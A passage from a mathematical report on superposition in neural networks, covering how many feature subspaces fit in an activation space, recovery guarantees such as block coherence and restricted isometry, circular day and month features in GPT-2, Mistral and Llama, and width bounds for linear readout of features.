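The double bars stand for the largest singular value. Block coherence does not depend on the signs of the overlaps, but in this sum overlaps of opposite sign cancel. If V_iᵀV_j is μ times the identity for half of the other features and −μ times the identity for the rest, the sum is zero.

When a fixed list of feature values is assigned to randomly chosen subspaces, the interference has an average part and a random part. The average part is the same as if every active feature had the mean overlap with feature i, so ν limits it. The random part varies with the choice of subspaces, and μ limits its likely size. This requires no assumption about the values, because all the randomness comes from which features are active.

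If both quantities are small enough and sr is at most d/2, Bajwa and Mixon prove that for all but a fraction of about e²/n of the possible active sets, the method finds every feature whose length is at least

c μ √(ln n) × √(‖z₁‖² + … + ‖z_n‖²),

where c is a constant. They emphasise that the total number of active coordinates, sr, can grow in proportion to d. This doesn't mean that the method finds them all. For s features of length 1, the last factor is √s, so finding every one requires s to be at most 1/(c²μ² ln n). At the overlap threshold this is d/(c² r ln n), which still grows much faster than the √(d/r) of the worst-case guarantee.

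The constant makes the theorem useless at the size of current models. It is always larger than 149, so for 10,000 planes the conditions require μ to be below about 0.0022. In 4,096 dimensions, μ cannot go below the block Welch bound, which is nine times as high. Only the limit's scaling with d, r and n carries over, and the calculation for random planes suggests that the true constant is far smaller.

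A weak feature is also less of a problem than earlier analyses of thresholding had implied. Bajwa and Mixon tested this with 1,250 twelve-dimensional groups in 3,000 dimensions. When they varied the length of one active group relative to the others, the average share of active groups found did not change. The theorem explains this result because it requires each feature to exceed a minimum strength set by the total strength of all the active features, so a weak one may go undetected without affecting the rest.

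Calderbank and colleagues showed that replacing some of the matrices V_i with −V_i can lower ν without changing μ. For 2,048 random planes in 128 dimensions, choosing the signs one at a time reduced ν from 0.018 to 0.0027. These sign changes leave the subspaces the same, so ν depends on the chosen bases as well as on the geometry. Engineers designing a code can choose the signs, but for a trained model the relevant property is whether the features' actual contributions tend to point the same way.

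A good packing also helps in the typical case. Calderbank and colleagues compared random planes with an algebraic arrangement at the overlap threshold, using the same number of planes and dimensions for both. Group thresholding missed fewer active features with the algebraic arrangement.

### Guarantees for every active set

Group thresholding works for most active sets. A guarantee for all of them that goes well beyond √(d/r) has to look at many subspaces at once. The block restricted isometry property does this. It requires that, for every choice of at most 2s active features and all their values,

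(1 − δ) Σ ‖z_i‖² ≤ ‖Σ V_i z_i‖² ≤ (1 + δ) Σ ‖z_i‖².

Any 2s of the subspaces then behave almost as if they were orthogonal. Boufounos and colleagues prove that ℓ2/ℓ1 minimisation recovers every set of s active features if δ is below 1/3. Eldar and colleagues note that such a property also makes recovery robust to noise and to signals that are only approximately block-sparse. This robustness matters because activation vectors contain an unexplained remainder.

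For random subspaces, a counting argument gives the necessary width. Fix 2s features and their values. The vectors V_i z_i then have fixed lengths and independent random directions, so the inequality fails with a probability of at most 2 exp(−Cd) for some constant C that depends on δ. The possible values form a sphere in 2sr dimensions, on which a net of 9^(2sr) points is fine enough. There are at most (en/2s)^(2s) ways to choose the features. Adding up the chances of failure shows that the property very probably holds once d exceeds a constant times

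sr + s ln(n/s).

The first term is the number of values to recover, and the second is roughly the information needed to specify which features are active. The sum is 365 for 50 active planes out of 10,000, and about 940 for 50 out of a billion. The constant can be large, so these sums are not sufficient widths. But they grow only linearly with s, while the width required by the coherence guarantee grows with s².

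The property is hard to check for a given dictionary. Eldar and colleagues point out that computing the restricted isometry constants of a matrix is NP-hard in general, whereas computing block coherence only requires comparing all pairs of blocks. The result shows that good dictionaries exist, but a trained model's features are not random subspaces, so it doesn't show whether a particular model has one.

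The methods compare as follows when the dictionary is known. The widths for the last two leave out constant factors.

| Decoder | Active sets covered | Width needed for s active features |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, random subspaces | all | 2sr |
| ℓ2/ℓ1 minimisation or block matching pursuit, μ at the threshold | all | about 4s²r |
| ℓ2/ℓ1 minimisation, random subspaces | all | sr + s ln(n/s) |
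| Group thresholding, μ at the threshold and small ν | most | sr ln n |

Of these decoders, group thresholding is the closest to what a single transformer layer could do, because it applies one fixed linear map and then makes a selection. The other decoders solve a search or optimisation problem for each activation vector.

### What knowing the groups gains

Without the grouping, the dictionary has nr separate directions, of which sr may be active. The usual guarantee for single directions is sr < ½(1 + 1/μ₁), where μ₁ is the largest inner product between basis vectors of different subspaces. Eldar and colleagues show that μ is at most rμ₁, so the guarantee that uses the groups covers at least as many features as this one.

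The gain from using the groups can be as large as a factor of r. When planes come from lines by multiplying each coordinate by the 2 × 2 identity matrix, μ₁ equals μ. At the threshold in 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee covers 23 planes with groups and 11 without. Other bases can reduce μ₁, but for a large collection it cannot fall below 1/64, so the guarantee without groups never covers more than 16 planes.

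Grouping also helps in the typical case. A point of length 1 in a plane can have two coordinates of 0.71, each of which is harder to distinguish from interference than the full length. In the example with 4.2 million random planes, separate coordinate thresholds that give the same number of false detections would miss each of these coordinates about 23% of the time. In experiments with 15,000 directions in 3,000 dimensions, Bajwa and Mixon found that group thresholding worked better with larger groups. Thresholding the coordinates separately gave almost the same results for every group size.

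Grouping coordinates into features also lowers the width required by restricted isometry. Boufounos and colleagues quote the standard result for ordinary sparse recovery, which needs a number of measurements proportional to k log(N/k) for k nonzero values out of N. If s of n features are active and each has r dimensions, k is sr and N is nr, so the width without groups is of order sr ln(n/s). With groups, the logarithm applies once per active feature instead of once per active coordinate, and the width is of order sr + s ln(n/s). For 50 active ten-dimensional features out of 10,000, this lowers the scale from about 2,650 to 765.

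## Superposition restated for subspaces, 2022 to 2024

Interpretability researchers first studied packing through experiments on networks small enough to draw. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that such networks arrange single directions in regular geometric figures. In 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues restated superposition for planes and larger subspaces and tried to count how many could fit.

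### Regular figures in small networks

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress n numbers into d dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each number x_i is the value of one feature, and it is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network computes h = w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n and estimates x_i as ReLU(w_i·h + b_i), where b_i is a learned constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the vectors w_i and the constants b_i to reduce the squared error.

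When features are rare, this becomes a packing problem, because almost every input that has any active feature has only one. If only feature j is active, with value 1, and the constants are zero, the error in reading feature i is the square of w_i·w_j when this product is positive, and zero otherwise. Directions of equal length therefore behave like points on a sphere that repel one another. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how repelling charges settle on a sphere.

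With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms, with each group at right angles to the others. Several of these shapes are optimal packings. Triangles and tetrahedra are simplices, which meet Rankin's bound, and a square antiprism is the best packing of eight points on a sphere.

But these are packings of points, and a good packing of points can be a poor packing of lines. The two features in an opposite pair lie on the same line, so their block coherence is 1. The pair still works because the feature values are never negative, so each feature moves h in its own direction along the line and the ReLU removes the negative reading of the other. Shi and colleagues calculate the squared error for two independent features that equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The total is 2p² if the features share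 the line, and p if one is stored and the other is read as zero, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. The days of the week could not share a plane with another feature in this way, because their points surround its centre and leave no side free.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the regular figures were partly a peculiarity of their toy model. Even small changes to the data distorted the figures. When one of the five features in a pentagon became rarer than the others, the pentagon stretched. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite features, and the network dropped the rare one. Features that occurred together lay at right angles where possible, while features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

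### Sharing out the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of the space each feature takes up. The capacity of feature i is

C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²,

where the sum includes j = i. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/2. The value is 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron, 2/5 in a pentagon and 3/8 in a square antiprism. Elhage and colleagues had plotted a quantity they called feature dimensionality and found that it clustered at these fractions. Shi and colleagues point out that the two quantities are identical.

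The features' capacities add up to at most d. Scherlis and colleagues prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and describe every arrangement that reaches the limit. The directions must split into mutually orthogonal groups, and within each group the matrices w_iw_iᵀ must add up to a multiple of the identity. The groups in the toy networks fit this description.

Their own toy network has a different task, which is to compute the weighted sum Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

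(k − 1) Σ (‖w_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ (w_i·w_j)²,

with the second sum over ordered pairs of different features. Here k is the mean of x_i⁴, which is large for features that are rarely active. The second term is twice the total squared overlap, the quantity that a tight frame minimises. This network therefore has a direct incentive to approach one.

At the optimum, if k is 3 or less, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. If k is above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, and their importances can differ by a factor of up to (k − 1)/2. For a feature that is active with probability p and then takes values spread evenly around zero, k is 9/(5p), so features can share dimensions when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1, the maximum factor is 8.5. The features that share dimensions in this network form one large group rather than many small figures, so the polygons depend on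 the task and the loss as well as the geometry.

### Capacity for subspaces

Scherlis and colleagues define capacity only for single directions. The following extension to subspaces is not from their paper, but its proof uses the same inequality.

Let W_i be the d × r matrix that writes feature i into the activation vector, let M_i = W_iW_iᵀ, and let S be the sum of all the M_i. Define

C_i = (tr M_i)² / tr(M_iS).

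When r = 1, this is the original formula. If the columns of W_i are orthonormal, M_i is the projection P_i, and the capacity is r² divided by the sum of tr(P_iP_j) over all j. A subspace orthogonal to all the others has capacity r.

To bound the sum, let S⁺ be the inverse of S on the space that the features span. The trace of M_i is the inner product of the matrices S^(1/2)M_i^(1/2) and (S⁺)^(1/2)M_i^(1/2), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

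(tr M_i)² ≤ tr(M_iS) × tr(M_iS⁺), and therefore C_i ≤ tr(M_iS⁺).

The right-hand sides sum to tr(SS⁺), the number of dimensions the features span, which is at most d. The capacities reach this total only if each subspace lies within a single eigenspace of S. For projections, this means that the subspaces split into mutually orthogonal groups, each a tight fusion frame for its span.

Three planes in four dimensions at 60° to one another have capacity 4/(2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 4/3 each, which adds up to the limit of 4. The five copies of 2,048 orthogonal planes from the earlier example also reach their limit, with a capacity of 0.4 per plane. Capacity depends on a feature's total overlap with the others, so it doesn't show how large the worst pairwise overlap is. The limit on the sum of capacities is a per-feature version of the fusion-frame bound on total overlap.

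For single directions, Scherlis and colleagues propose tr(M_iS⁺) in an appendix as an alternative definition of capacity. They suspected, without checking, that it measures how well the best linear readout recovers a feature. They were right, and the same holds for subspaces. If the feature values are uncorrelated and have variance 1 in every coordinate, S is the covariance matrix of h, and the standard regression formula gives tr(M_iS⁺) as the share of variance explained, summed over the feature's r coordinates.

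The two definitions differ on the planes A, B and C from the four-dimensional example, where A and B share a direction and A and C meet at 45°. The original definition gives each plane in either pair a capacity of 4/3, since both pairs have a squared overlap of 1. The alternative gives A and C, which a linear map can separate perfectly, a capacity of 2 each, but gives A and B only 1.5 each. The alternative does not account for noise. Under it, two nearly identical planes that meet only at the origin still have a capacity of 2 each, which drops to 1 when they coincide.

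### Features that do not split

A calculation about planes matters for language models only if some of their features really need a plane. Engels and colleagues define an r-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a point in r-dimensional space to each input in some set, the inputs on which the feature is active. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

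- a and b are statistically independent
- the distribution is a mixture of two parts that do not overlap, one of which has b = 0 and so takes up fewer dimensions

A feature made up of latitude and longitude could split into independent parts. A set of dog breeds with a separate axis for each breed is a mixture. A feature that does not split in either way is irreducible.

Real data rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, and the mixture condition is too broad if taken literally. The seven days form seven separate points, and a straight line through two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution, so the days would count as a mixture. Engels and colleagues therefore use graded versions of both conditions. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow band. With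 their choice of band width, a regular heptagon has a mixture index of 2/7, while a feature consisting of two separate lines would score at least 1/2.

The multidimensional superposition hypothesis is that an activation vector is a sum Σ V_iz_i of sparse, irreducible, low-dimensional features, with far more features than dimensions and nearly orthogonal subspaces. "Nearly orthogonal" means that unit vectors from different subspaces have an inner product of at most a tolerance δ. In this report's notation, the collection's block coherence μ is at most δ.

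In their paper's title, Engels and colleagues describe circular features, such as the one for days, as not "one-dimensionally linear". An early version set off a debate about what "linear" means. They accept the distinction Chris Olah drew in Anthropic's 2024 notes and dispute only the claim that every feature has one dimension. Mapping a day's number to a point z_i on the circle is not linear, but mapping that point to the activation vector is. Doubling z_i doubles the feature's contribution to the vector, and the contributions of different features add.

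### Circles in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity. An autoencoder with only two vectors for a circular feature would have to use both for most points on the circle. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the dictionary is likely to contain many vectors spread around the plane, which form a cluster. In GPT-2, the clusters for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score that combined the two indices. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

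The next step was to test whether models use the circles for arithmetic with days and months, such as working out which month is four months after January.

| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, so a circle alone is no proof that a model calculates with it.

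For Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues located the circle within the five directions of greatest variation. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they moved the point to other positions in Mistral's plane, the predicted day depended on the angle. The circle is therefore enough to carry the day into the calculation. Because the intervention averages away the rest of the activation, it doesn't rule out that the model also represents the day elsewhere.

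A further test used the plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral. After the activation was edited in that plane, the original answer scored on average 2.01 lower than the new one, compared with 2.58 lower for a plane fitted directly to the prompts. Applied to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still produced a gap of 2.32, while the fitted plane had no effect. This makes it less likely that the circle is an artefact of fitting.

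The evidence for the rest of the hypothesis is thinner. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features of this kind and could not tell whether models have few or their method misses them. The clustering also does not show that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal. Engels and colleagues argue that if vectors in different clusters have cosines below some threshold, the spaces the clusters span are approximately orthogonal to the same degree. This can fail when two vectors in a cluster are close together, because a small difference between their overlaps with an outside vector becomes a large overlap in the direction that separates them. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, a unit vector in their plane can overlap the outside vector by up to 4.5 times the threshold. Later studies of trained models measured principal angles, which is necessary to establish near-orthogonality.

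### The capacity theorem

Engels and colleagues also ask how many r-dimensional subspaces fit in d dimensions with block coherence at most μ. Their lower bound starts from the fact that, for some constant C, there are exp(Cdε²) unit vectors in d dimensions whose pairwise cosines are all at most ε in absolute value. They divide these vectors into blocks of r, and each block spans a subspace.

The remaining step is to bound the overlap between two blocks. A unit vector in a block is a combination of its r vectors, and because these are nearly orthogonal, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most √(r/(1 − rε)). The inner product of unit vectors from two different blocks is at most ε times the product of two such sums, so

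μ ≤ rε/(1 − rε).

Solving for ε gives ε = μ/(r(1 + μ)), and the number of subspaces is at least

(1/r) exp(Cdμ²/(r²(1 + μ)²)).

The exponent is of order dμ²/r². Going from lines to ten-dimensional features would divide it by about a hundred.

For the upper bound, the proof places many nearly orthogonal vectors inside each subspace. Vectors from different subspaces are nearly orthogonal by assumption, so all of them together form one large collection in d dimensions, and the limit for single vectors applies to it. The proof arrives at

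n < exp(C(d − r)μ² log(1/μ)).

The printed theorem has d − rμ log(1/μ) in the exponent instead of (d − r)μ² log(1/μ), which would make the limit far weaker. At μ = 0.1, the leading term is no longer multiplied by μ² log(1/μ), or about 0.023, so the exponent is roughly 43 times as large for the same constant.

The version in the proof also has a gap. It takes both counts from a 2003 result by Noga Alon, which gives an upper bound on how many nearly orthogonal vectors can exist. That bound applies to the whole space, but inside each subspace the argument needs a lower bound instead.

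A weaker conclusion survives. Let N(k, μ) be the largest number of lines in k dimensions whose cosines are all at most μ. Filling every subspace with as many such lines as it can hold gives

n × N(r, μ) ≤ N(d, μ).

For planes with μ below 0.5, N(2, μ) is 2, so at most half as many planes as lines can fit. The gap in the proof makes little practical difference when r is small, because replacing d − r with d hardly changes the exponent. The upper bound therefore grows at nearly the same rate for planes as for lines, and it contains nothing corresponding to the r² in the lower bound.

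### How much a higher dimension costs

Engels and colleagues note the large gap between their bounds. They write that if the lower bound is close to the truth, models have a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

The lower bound is well below the true maximum. For d = 4,096, r = 10 and a generous tolerance of μ = 0.5, the construction needs vectors with cosines of at most 0.033. With C at about 1/4, its value for random vectors, the bound guarantees only three such vectors, too few for a single block of ten. Drawing whole subspaces at random, as in the earlier proof of exponential growth, gives exp(dμ²/16 − r ln 9), or about e⁴², subspaces. The table compares the two methods at the same width and tolerance.

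| Feature dimension r | Mutually orthogonal subspaces | Guaranteed by blocks of vectors | Guaranteed by random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 10¹² | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 819 | 19 | 10²³ |
| 10 | 409 | 0.3 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | 204 | less than 0.1 | 5 × 10⁸ |

The block construction loses so much because it guarantees only that every cosine between two blocks is at most ε. In the worst case, all r² cosines equal ε and the largest overlap between the subspaces is rε. Random vectors almost never reach this worst case because their inner products have mixed signs, and the largest overlap between two random subspaces grows roughly as √r.

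Low-dimensional features still have some advantage, mainly when the overlap a model can tolerate is close to the threshold √(r/d). In 4,096 dimensions, the threshold reaches a tolerance of 0.1 at r = 41, and for larger r no collection of more than 8.4 million subspaces can stay within that tolerance.

Higher-dimensional features also use more of the total capacity. For 10,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the average capacity is at most 0.41 per feature, whatever their dimension. If feature values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear readout can therefore explain at most 41% of the variance on average when the features are lines and 20% when they are planes. These percentages assume that every feature has the same dimension. Engels and colleagues note the same limitation in their theorem, since many features of a real model may need only one dimension.

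Despite these drawbacks, a second dimension can let a feature's values sit farther apart. Seven evenly spaced points on a line from −1 to 1, one for each day of the week, are 0.33 apart, while neighbouring days on the unit circle are 0.87 apart. Moving from the circle to the line therefore reduces the interference that a readout can tolerate from 0.43 to 0.17, a factor of 2.6. Typical interference also falls, because there is one coordinate to disturb instead of two, but only by a factor of √2. A line would also put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. By this reckoning, a plane is better for days even though it uses twice as many dimensions.

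### Points and the planes that contain them

Block coherence covers every unit vector in a subspace, but a feature may occupy only a few points or a short curve in it. In the plots by Engels and colleagues, the days of the week mostly sit near the corners of a heptagon, though Mistral 7B uses some of the space between them. For "very early" or "very late" on a day, the point shifts towards the previous or the next day. Shi and colleagues cite other work that found that language models represent some quantities along curved manifolds.

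For days of the week, the distinction hardly matters. Some day always lies within 12.9° of the direction in the plane that overlaps most with another feature's subspace, or of its opposite. That day interferes with the other feature at at least 97% of the strength that block coherence allows.

Block coherence can greatly overstate the overlap between features when a feature occupies only a short arc of its plane. Let planes A and B share the direction e₁ again, so that μ is 1. If the feature in B only takes values within 15° of e₃, which is at right angles to A, its projection onto A is never longer than sin 15°, or 0.26. Opposite pairs in the toy networks are a more extreme case, since the two features occupy opposite halves of the same line.

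Knowing the curve can even resolve an ambiguity between subspaces that intersect. Suppose the features in A and B always have length 1 and lie at angles a and b from e₂ and e₃. Their sum is

(sin a + sin b)e₁ + (cos a)e₂ + (cos b)e₃.

The last two coordinates determine the angles up to sign, and the first determines their signs unless sin a + sin b = 0. A nonlinear decoder could therefore nearly always recover both features, even though the planes share a direction. This recovery depends on each feature having a fixed length. If the intensity of each feature also varies, as it does for the circles in GPT-2, there are four unknowns and only three coordinates, so the coordinates no longer determine both features.

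The extended capacity formula can account for the points a feature occupies if M_i is the average of the outer products V_iz_iz_iᵀV_iᵀ over those points. A feature orthogonal to all others then has capacity (tr M_i)²/tr(M_i²), which is 2 for the days of the week and 1.05 for a feature spread evenly over a 30° arc. By this measure, a short arc takes up barely more capacity than a line, although the smallest subspace that contains it is a plane.

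## Reading features with one fixed linear map, 2024 to 2026

A transformer layer begins with a fixed linear map, so it may have no direct way to use a feature that sparse optimisation could recover from the activation vector.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that interpretability researchers had often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector h is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a fixed probe vector b_i whose inner product with h gives the feature's value to within an error ε. They ask how many dimensions the activation space needs for both to hold.

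### Every combination of active features

Garg and colleagues require the probes to work for every combination of at most s active features out of n, where each feature has a value between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order s² log n is enough and that a width of order (s²/log s) log(n/s) is necessary. Recovering the features by sparse optimisation needs a width of only order s log(n/s).

The sufficient width comes from giving features nearly orthogonal directions and reading each feature with its own direction. If no two directions have an inner product above ε/s, then s active features change any reading by at most ε. Vectors with entries ±1/√d and random signs can achieve this once d exceeds 4s² ln n/ε². An error below 1/2 is small enough to tell 0 from 1. At that tolerance, by this formula, a width of 4,096 is enough for five active features out of 10,000, or three out of a billion.

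For the necessary width, let a_j be the direction of feature j. The n × n matrix of inner products b_i·a_j has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. By Noga Alon's 2003 theorem, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has high rank, so if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/s. One such pair does not make the error too large, because that happens only when s features interfere at once. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every group of n/(4s + 1) features and find an interfering pair in each. By Turán's theorem from graph theory, there are then so many such pairs that some probe overlaps by more than ε/s with at least 2s features. At least s of these overlaps have the same sign, and activating those s features together produces an error above ε.

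The argument applies only when n is above 5s³/ε², which is 2.5 million features for s = 50 and ε = 1/2.

Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU does not change the result much. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, where each probe only has to give a higher value when its feature is on. Their printed proof covers interference that makes an inactive feature look active. The same argument, with a slightly larger constant, also covers interference of the opposite sign, which can hide an active feature.

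### Writing in one direction and reading in another

The probe for a feature need not point in the direction that represents it. Garg and colleagues take nearly orthogonal vectors c_i and two vectors p and q that are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the c_i. For example, they represent feature i by c_i + 3p and read it with c_i + 3q. The directions of any two features then have a cosine of about 0.9, but the probes still work because p and q are nearly orthogonal. The construction increases the required width by only a constant factor.

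A packing bound on the feature directions therefore doesn't by itself limit a linear readout, but a bound of the same form applies to the overlaps between probes and directions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that if each feature's probe b_i and direction a_i satisfy b_i·a_i = 1, the average of (b_i·a_j)² over all pairs with i ≠ j is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which is the Welch bound. The matrix of inner products has rank at most d and trace n, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squares of its entries sum to at least n²/d. The diagonal entries contribute n to that sum, and the rest is interference.

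They also find the probe for each feature that minimizes the sum of squared overlaps with the other features. The minimum is 1/C − 1, where C is the alternative capacity that Scherlis and colleagues proposed. With 10,000 lines in 4,096 dimensions, C averages at most 0.41, and the minimum for a feature with C = 0.41 is 1.44.

### An exact limit for one ReLU layer

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) return to the toy networks from Elhage and colleagues, which compute ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions. They study when this output is nonzero for exactly the active features, assuming that each entry of x is 0 or 1.

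Suppose the columns of W have length 1. An inactive feature's reading is highest when the s features with the largest positive overlaps with it are active. An active feature's reading is lowest when the s − 1 features with the most negative overlaps with it are also active. A suitable bias exists exactly when, for every feature, the absolute values of these two sets of overlaps sum to less than 1. Anyone who knows W can check this by sorting the overlaps, which is far easier than checking the restricted isometry property.

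For an equiangular tight frame, a set of lines that meets the Welch bound, every overlap is μ or −μ. If the frame has more than d + 1 lines, the largest number of active features that a bias can always handle is ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋. For example, the 276 lines in 23 dimensions have μ = 1/5, so the limit is two. To prove the general limit, Ivanitskiy and colleagues ruled out frames whose overlaps mostly have one sign by showing that positive and negative overlaps are fairly evenly balanced for all but at most one line.

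This limit always equals the largest s below ½(1 + 1/μ), the number that the coherence condition guarantees for sparse optimisation. On these frames, one ReLU layer therefore matches the older guarantee for far more elaborate decoders. Above this limit, optimisation may still succeed, but the ReLU layer fails for at least one active set.

The worst-case limit is much less certain for random directions. For 10,000 Gaussian directions in 4,096 dimensions, the theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues puts the limit between 3 and 215 active features, with at least 90% probability.

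### Most combinations of active features

A readout can fail for a few sets of active features and still work for nearly all of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 lines in 25 dimensions, where the worst-case limit is three active features but a ReLU layer correctly identifies six.

They also prove a general result for features that are active independently with equal probability. The bias subtracts the average interference, leaving only the fluctuations. In a tight frame, their variance is at most s/d, where s is now the expected number of active features. If the coherence is well below 1/log n, the layer identifies the active set with high probability for s up to order d/log n.

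At the size of current models, the constants outweigh this advantage. For example, three orthonormal bases in 4,096 dimensions give 12,288 lines, with overlaps of 1/64 between lines from different bases. For these lines, the theorem covers an average of 24 active features with 99% probability, while the worst-case condition covers every set of 32.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, lets the feature values be anything between −1 and 1 and assumes random directions. For a fixed active set and no noise, a reading error of ε or more has a probability of at most δ if

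d ≥ (2s/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

With ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, a width of 4,096 handles 35 active features out of 10,000, or 19 out of a billion. The worst-case formula gave five and three for the same tolerance. In simulations with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, a Gaussian approximation based on the same reasoning came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

The active set and its values are chosen before the directions are drawn at random, so any particular dictionary may still fail on some sets. A trained model learns its directions from data in which certain features occur together, and neither the random case nor the worst case describes this well. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

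The exact width for random directions is also known to first order. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, consider features that are on or off, active sets chosen at random and a common threshold for all readings. As s and n/s grow, the probability that every reading is correct jumps from near zero to near one at a width of about

s(√(2 ln s) + √(2 ln(n − s)))².

The two square roots come from the largest disturbances among the active and the inactive features. For 10,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 78 active features, though it is only approximate at this size. When ln s is much smaller than ln n, the width is about 2s ln n, the same as for standard sparse optimisation. In that regime, a linear readout does almost as well as sparse optimisation on most active sets, and the large gap between the two decoders occurs only in the worst case.

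The same limits apply to the tools researchers use to find features. Vompa points out that the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder is one linear map followed by a simple selection, so a model could store features more densely than such an encoder can read. A test on Qwen3-4B gave mixed results. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from a one-step encoder raised its prediction loss by 0.100, compared with 0.041 for a method that extracts features in 32 successive steps. But another iterative method, run for 16 steps, raised the loss by 0.132, more than the one-step encoder did.

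### The width that subspaces need

Garg and colleagues leave the multidimensional features described by Engels and colleagues to future work, and there seems to be no published theorem on linear access to subspaces. The results below extend the arguments above and do not come from those papers.

Assume that every feature value z_j has length at most 1. Projecting h onto the subspace of an inactive feature then gives interference of at most sμ. Dalili and Mahdavi bound interference in the same way in their analysis of subspace features. If the block coherence μ is at the overlap threshold √(r/d), the interference stays within ε when

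d ≥ s²r/ε².

For suitable d and r, up to (d/r)² subspaces can be arranged at the threshold, so the width needs no log n factor for that many features. For more subspaces, the earlier proof with random subspaces shows that a width of 16(s²/ε²)(ln n + r ln 9) is sufficient.

If each coordinate were treated as a separate feature, up to sr of nr features would be active, and the theorem for single directions would require a larger width, of order (sr)² log(nr)/ε². The smaller width depends on the assumption about the length of z_j. If each of its r coordinates could independently reach 1, its length could be √r, and the requirement at the threshold would rise to s²r²/ε².

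By the trace argument, no linear readout can work with far fewer than s²r/ε² dimensions when n is large. Let the r × d matrix G_i read feature i, and suppose G_iV_i is the identity, so that the reading is correct when feature i is active alone. The blocks G_iV_j form a matrix with nr rows, rank at most d and trace nr, so its squared entries add up to at least (nr)²/d. The diagonal blocks contribute nr to this sum, so in at least one row the squared entries outside the diagonal block add up to at least nr/d − 1.

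That row gives one coordinate of the reading of some feature i. Let t_j be the length of the part of the row that belongs to feature j. If feature i is inactive, s other features can take values that all push this coordinate the same way, and the error is then the sum of their t_j. To keep it within ε for every active set, the s largest t_j must add up to at most ε, so none of the rest can exceed ε/s. The squares of all the t_j then add up to at most ε² + nε²/s², which gives

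nr/d − 1 ≤ ε² + nε²/s².

When nr is much larger than d, this inequality becomes d ≥ s²r/ε², up to a small correction. For 4.2 million planes in 4,096 dimensions and the tolerance of 0.43 for days of the week, the arrangement at the threshold keeps every reading within tolerance when up to 19 features are active. The inequality implies that no arrangement of that many planes can do this with 20 active features, whichever linear maps are used to read the features.

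Restricting every feature to one direction in its subspace gives the problem that Garg and colleagues studied, so a width of order (s²/log s) log(n/s) is also necessary for subspaces. For a fixed tolerance, the necessary and sufficient widths therefore differ by at most a factor of order log s.

For most active sets, features with more dimensions need little extra width. When a fixed vector of length √s is projected onto n random r-dimensional subspaces, the longest projection has length about √(s/d) × (√r + √(2 ln n)), so a width of order s(r + log n)/ε² is enough. With a tolerance of 0.43 and a failure probability of 1%, a width of 4,096 handles about 27 active features out of 10,000 random planes. Vompa's formula gives a similar number for lines, 26, because the logarithm matters far more than the second dimension at this size.

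The following table gives the order of the sufficient width for random directions or subspaces, without constants and the factor 1/ε².

| Active sets covered | Single directions | Subspaces of dimension r |
|---|---|---|
| Every set of s features | s² log n | s²(r + log n) |
| Most sets of s features | s log n | s(r + log n) |

### Computing new features

A network can store exponentially many features but can compute far fewer new ones from them. Adler and Shavit (2024) derive this limit in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* by counting tasks. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of n pairwise ANDs, each of which is on when both of its inputs are on. Its parameters must specify the list, which takes order n log n bits. A fixed number of d × d matrices with a constant number of bits per entry holds order d² bits, so n can be at most of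 order d²/log d. For a width of d = 4,096, d²/log₂ d is about 1.4 million, but the theorem doesn't give the constant factor.

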